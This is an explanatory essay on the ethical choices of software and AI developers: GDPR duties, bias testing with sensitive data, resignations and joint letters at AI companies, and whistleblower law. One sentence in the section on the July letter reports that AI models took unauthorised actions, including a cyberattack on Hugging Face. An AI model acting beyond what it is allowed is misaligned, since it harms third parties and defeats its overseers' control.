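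Under the GDPR, a company normally has a month to respond to an erasure request, so an engineer could delete recordings by hand at first, provided that the team knows where all the copies are. But the company must complete an impact assessment before the processing begins. The developer can therefore accept a delay to the deletion tool and concentrate on the assessment. She could also suggest a smaller release that does not store recordings.

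A manager who thinks only about money may still prefer to take the risk. In an invented example, a delay would cost €200,000 and going ahead carries a 2% chance of a €5 million fine, so the expected fine is only €100,000. If the authority might also order the company to stop processing, at a cost of €20 million, the same 2% chance adds €400,000 to the expected loss and the delay becomes cheaper. This may be why some of McCormack and colleagues' participants thought that banning an activity would influence companies more than fining them.

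The calculation does not make the release lawful, and the developer shouldn't sign an assessment she knows is incomplete. She can ask whoever has authority over the release to record the decision and the reasons for it. She can also go to the data protection officer, who can take the matter to top management without the manager's permission. If that fails and she reports a breach, whistleblower law may protect her. Her position is stronger here than in the dispute over the optional location feature, because the manager cannot dismiss a legal duty as a personal preference.

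### When conscience wants data that the law restricts

A team that builds software to screen job applicants may want to know whether it unfairly rejects people from some ethnic groups. The obvious test is to compare results by ethnicity, but ethnicity is one of the special categories of data in Article 9. Applicants could give explicit consent, but consent is valid only if freely given, and someone who wants a job may be afraid to refuse. In *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (2023), Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the GDPR generally prevents companies from using such data for this purpose. The restriction protects applicants, since a list of their ethnic origins could leak, or a later manager could use it to discriminate. UK law tries to address both concerns by expressly allowing some use of sensitive data to monitor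 equality of opportunity.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants, use special categories of data only when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, withhold them from other organisations, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. The provider's other duties under the GDPR still apply.

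This version of the exception would not normally help the transcription company, because an ordinary transcription app isn't high-risk. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed a broader exception that would cover other AI systems and the organisations that use them. By July 2026 the AI part of the package had become law but the changes to the GDPR had not, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). A team relying on the exception should use the amended Act, not the 2024 text.

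Practitioners can often learn a lot without recording any applicant's ethnicity. They can submit identical applications under names that people associate with different groups and see whether the scores change. The transcription team can pay volunteers with different accents to test the app, with their explicit consent and no job at stake. Guessing real applicants' ethnicity from their names does not get around the law, because the Court of Justice's 2022 ruling suggests that Article 9 covers such inferences too.

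If the team does need real data, it can limit the amount. Suppose the software accepts 30% of applicants from one group and 20% from another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the team needs about 290 people from each group, which may be far fewer than it has in its database. But if one group makes up a tenth of applicants, the team would have to ask about 2,900 people to find 290 from that group, even if everyone answered. The developer who wants the test can take these figures to the data protection officer and explain why other methods are inadequate, who would see the data and when the team would delete them.

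She may still not be allowed to collect the data. Wanting to prevent discrimination does not entitle her to collect it anyway, because the people she wants to help would also suffer most if it leaked. She can tell customers that nobody has been able to test the software properly for ethnic bias, and argue that they should not use it to reject applicants automatically.

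## Resignations, refusals and joint letters

A developer who has lost an argument about something she thinks is wrong can leave, keep objecting or say nothing. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when a company, organisation or state gets worse. Exit means leaving, and voice means trying to change the organisation by complaining, persuading or protesting. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and often gives them a reason to speak up, but a loyal employee may also stay silent and hope that things improve.

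Resigning and objecting from within can work against each other. Managers listen more carefully to an employee who might leave and would be hard to replace. But the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, so the organisation loses its best critics. Suppose six of the ten people on a launch committee want to delay a product, and a delay needs six votes. If two of the six resign and the company replaces them with people who want to release on time, the delay gets only four votes. The resignations have made the outcome worse, unless they also create outside pressure on the company.

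Hirschman noticed that some people cannot fully exit. A customer who switches to another make of car escapes the faults of the old one, but a researcher who leaves an AI company because its products could cause a catastrophe would still be affected if one happened. For people in this position, he argued, the choice is between voice from within and voice from outside. The best-known resignations in AI fit this description well, because the people who left also published their reasons.

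Public cases can show that people sometimes act on their values, even when doing so hurts them, but not how often. Journalists report dramatic departures, not the people who leave quietly or stay despite doubts. If 20 of a company's 5,000 employees publicly resign over safety in a year, they might be everyone with a serious objection, or 1% of the 2,000 people who have one. Survey answers suggest that many developers would go along with a request they disliked, but journalists have no reason to cover them.

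### Missile defence and drone footage

In 1985 David Parnas, a leading software engineer, joined a panel advising the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The panel paid $1,000 a day. Parnas had worked on military software before and did not object to it in general. He resigned within weeks because he thought nobody could make the shield's software trustworthy. It would have to work the first time, against weapons and tactics that its designers could only guess at, and no test could reproduce a real attack. He published his argument as a series of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

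The essays made software a central issue in the public debate, but the rest of the panel reported that the computing was feasible with a less centralised system, and Congress kept funding the programme. The Clinton administration ended it in its original form in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Parnas's resignation is good evidence of moral integrity, since he could have kept well-paid work by staying quiet, but it gives little reason to think that one person's exit can stop a project with strong political support.

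Google's staff had more success in 2018, at least for a time. The company had a contract for Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

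The protest is the most likely reason for both decisions, because Google had defended the contract until then. The contract was also small by Google's standards, so the company lost little revenue by giving it up. Staff changed what Google did, but Project Maven continued and the Pentagon could still buy the work from other contractors.

In February 2025, less than seven years after pledging not to develop AI for weapons, Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The revised principles still mention human oversight, international law and human rights, but a team can no longer reject a weapons project just by citing the pledge. Many of the employees who signed the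 2018 letter had probably left by then, and nobody outside the company could enforce its voluntary promise.

### Military work in 2026

Staff again raised concerns about military work in February 2026, after the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to insist on the same limits. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

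Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned in March over that agreement. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they received. OpenAI replied that the agreement excluded domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI had already added wording on surveillance after public criticism, so her resignation did not cause that change. Objections from staff may have contributed to it.

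The dispute differs from Project Maven because a company's leaders were the first to refuse. When a chief executive objects, the company can refuse a customer without any employee resigning. The consequences also fall on the whole company, which may explain why employees of its competitors wanted their leaders to take the same position.

### The July letter

In July 2026 employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about AI systems that do AI research. They warned that progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for a pause, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace this work deliberately.

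The letter had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Its website later listed 1,171, and by September the total had passed 1,300, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). It is hard to say what share of the workforce this represents, because Google and Meta employ many people who do not work on AI.

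Some of the companies' leaders signed the letter themselves, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Signing was therefore much safer than opposing Project Maven had been. This makes a signature weaker evidence of integrity, since an employee might sign because her manager had rather than from deep concern.

Signing a joint letter can be useful even when it requires little sacrifice. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. If most researchers privately want a slower pace but each believes that colleagues do not, a public list of names corrects the mistake. The computer science students whom Abdalla and colleagues surveyed may have made the same mistake about their peers. Schulman also wanted companies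 to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Some things changed over the following weeks, but the letter was only one possible cause. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. These included a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, which would have worried managers even without the letter. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. By the start of October, OpenAI and other US technology companies had signed a voluntary safety pledge with President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The pledge fell short of the international effort the signatories of the letter had requested.

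### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings in February 2026. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September attracted far more attention. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI in search of a more cautious approach, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026).

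In a series of posts on X, Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood this but believed they had to build it first because nobody else would act responsibly. He hoped American companies would agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

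Coxon left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Giving up the shares makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI at least as severely. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He objected to the race itself and to the shortcuts he expected it to produce, so Anthropic could not have satisfied him by correcting a particular mistake.

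Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees were the most worried. Both voiced their concerns without resigning, which shows that people can share Coxon's beliefs and still choose to work at Anthropic.

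Coxon's resignation had its clearest effects outside Anthropic. The announcement had more than 115 million views within days. *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and that Representative Lori Trahan called on Congress to act. Trahan had recently introduced her own bill, so the resignation gave her an occasion to press for it. Anthropic continued to prepare for a stock market listing. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that the company had also removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. Like Google's weapons pledge, that pledge had depended on the company's willingness to keep it.

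### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches. By early October he had resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The company releases a product, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

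Robinson called his colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but said that a company sprinting from launch to launch was not careful enough, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and several layers of backup prevent one human error from causing a disaster. If he is right, hiring more conscientious people would not be enough, because the schedule would leave them no time to act on their good intentions. Robinson is only one witness, and he had decided to leave, but he had less reason than most critics to be generous to his colleagues.

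OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures overlap with what Robinson wanted, but the company did not say it would slow its launches.

Constantin writes that in the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed its own safety tests. The decision came before Robinson's essay, so the essay did not cause it. It is evidence that OpenAI sometimes puts safety ahead of a release, but it is compatible with Robinson's complaint, since a company can stop one unsafe launch and still work in a way that makes the next one likely.

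OpenAI had also just dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information in a matter that involved an outside evaluation organisation. The researchers said the company was putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). All three had recently posted publicly about AI safety. Outsiders cannot easily judge such a dispute because the information that would settle it is confidential. Whoever is right, other employees may conclude that speaking to people outside the company is dangerous.

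### The argument over staying or leaving

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer deep learning, the method behind current AI, addressed an open letter to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he wrote that he had minimised colleagues' warnings for years because he needed to believe that the work he loved was harmless, and he asked his readers to consider whether they were doing the same.

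Bengio accepts that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than anyone outside. He thinks this does not outweigh the harm, because safety teams are not slowing the race enough and their work sometimes conflicts with the company's aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the claim that a responsible company must reach the most powerful AI before a less responsible one does. A weakness of this claim is that several companies rely on it, though at most one can be the most responsible.

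In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. People who leave their jobs could join it, so he is also a recruiter. That doesn't make him wrong, but his readers should allow for this interest, as they would with a chief executive who urged them to stay.

People who stay can reasonably argue that if a careful researcher resigns, the company will give her work to someone who may be less careful or less willing to object. Some dangers also appear only in the most capable models, and few outsiders can study those before release. Anthropic made this case for safety research at the frontier in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). OpenAI's cancelled Astra launch offers some support for staying, because somebody inside had to design the tests, run them and accept the results. Hubinger's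 warning also carried weight because he leads safety research at the company he was describing.

*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) says that Joe Benton's former colleagues feel they must choose between stopping, which would let less conscientious people replace them, and continuing, which would risk taking part in enormous harm. Benton had worked for Hubinger and says that Hubinger's warning is sincere. He nevertheless left to join METR, the independent evaluation group, because he thought political pressure for restraint would not develop while the public could not see inside the companies. Hirschman described this kind of voice from outside, although METR may get some access to the systems it evaluates.

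The case for staying depends on how much difference one person makes compared with her likely successor. It is stronger for someone who can block a launch than for someone whose reports arrive after the decision. It also depends on what her work is for. A test that can stop an unsafe model reduces risk, whereas a safeguard that only makes customers feel comfortable could speed up the AI race. She also has to be willing to use her position to speak up. Bengio quotes an interview in which Coxon described colleagues who had accepted the race and carried on working, even though they saw a decent chance of disaster.

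The case for leaving depends on what departures achieve and on the job the person leaves. Departures could reduce risk if they persuade legislators or make it hard for companies to hire, even when the people who leave were doing useful work. If companies replace those people within weeks, the main result may be a less cautious staff, as on the imaginary launch committee. Coxon was making models more capable, whereas a safety researcher might have restrained the company by staying. Bengio's advice is therefore easiest to defend for people in jobs like Coxon's, although he addressed it to everyone who puts safety first.

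People who stay and people who leave can both deceive themselves. Someone who stays keeps a high salary and interesting work, and someone who leaves may enjoy a clear conscience without checking whether leaving helped anybody. Hirschman saw that the worse a bad policy becomes, the more the officials who stay on under it can tell themselves that they are needed to prevent something worse, so no event ever seems to justify leaving. An employee can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her resign, such as a launch that overrides a failed safety test, and giving a copy to a friend.

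### What protects people who speak

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that forbade them to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported the terms in May, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take back vested shares. Kokotajlo's refusal helped to remove a restriction on everyone who left later, but publicity was also essential, since the company had used the agreements for years before the press reported them.

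Legislators have since added some protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive already covered breaches of data protection law, and since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive, applied to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
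| Who has protection | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the relevant authority | The company's internal channel or a public authority |
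| Going public | Not protected by SB 53 | Protected under certain conditions |

Under SB 53, a developer of the most powerful models may not retaliate against a covered employee for making a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates on their response. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

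The definitions exclude many people and many concerns. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A biased hiring system or a log that exposes someone to a violent partner would not qualify. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not count as a covered employee. Robinson had a safety role, but the permitted channels do not include magazine essays or conversations with outside evaluation groups. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who report a suspected breach of law to the government, but it does not help much when the dangerous conduct is legal.

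SB 53 also has political opponents. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but employees may hesitate to rely on a law that the federal government might challenge.

The EU directive is broader. It shifts the burden of proof to an employer who punishes someone for reporting, and it allows people to go public if the authorities fail to take appropriate action in time, normally within three months. They can go public immediately if they have good reason to believe the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. The European Commission's AI Office has run a confidential channel for reports about the AI Act since November 2025.

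However, the directive works through national laws, which differ, and an employee in San Francisco may get little help from them if an American company dismisses her. It also protects people who report breaches, but not those who raise only moral objections. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, which is when much of what worried Coxon and Benton happens.

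If the transcription app developer works in the EU, the directive should protect her when she reports the missing impact assessment, but probably not when she objects to the lawful location feature. In that dispute she would depend on ordinary employment law, her colleagues' support and her own savings.
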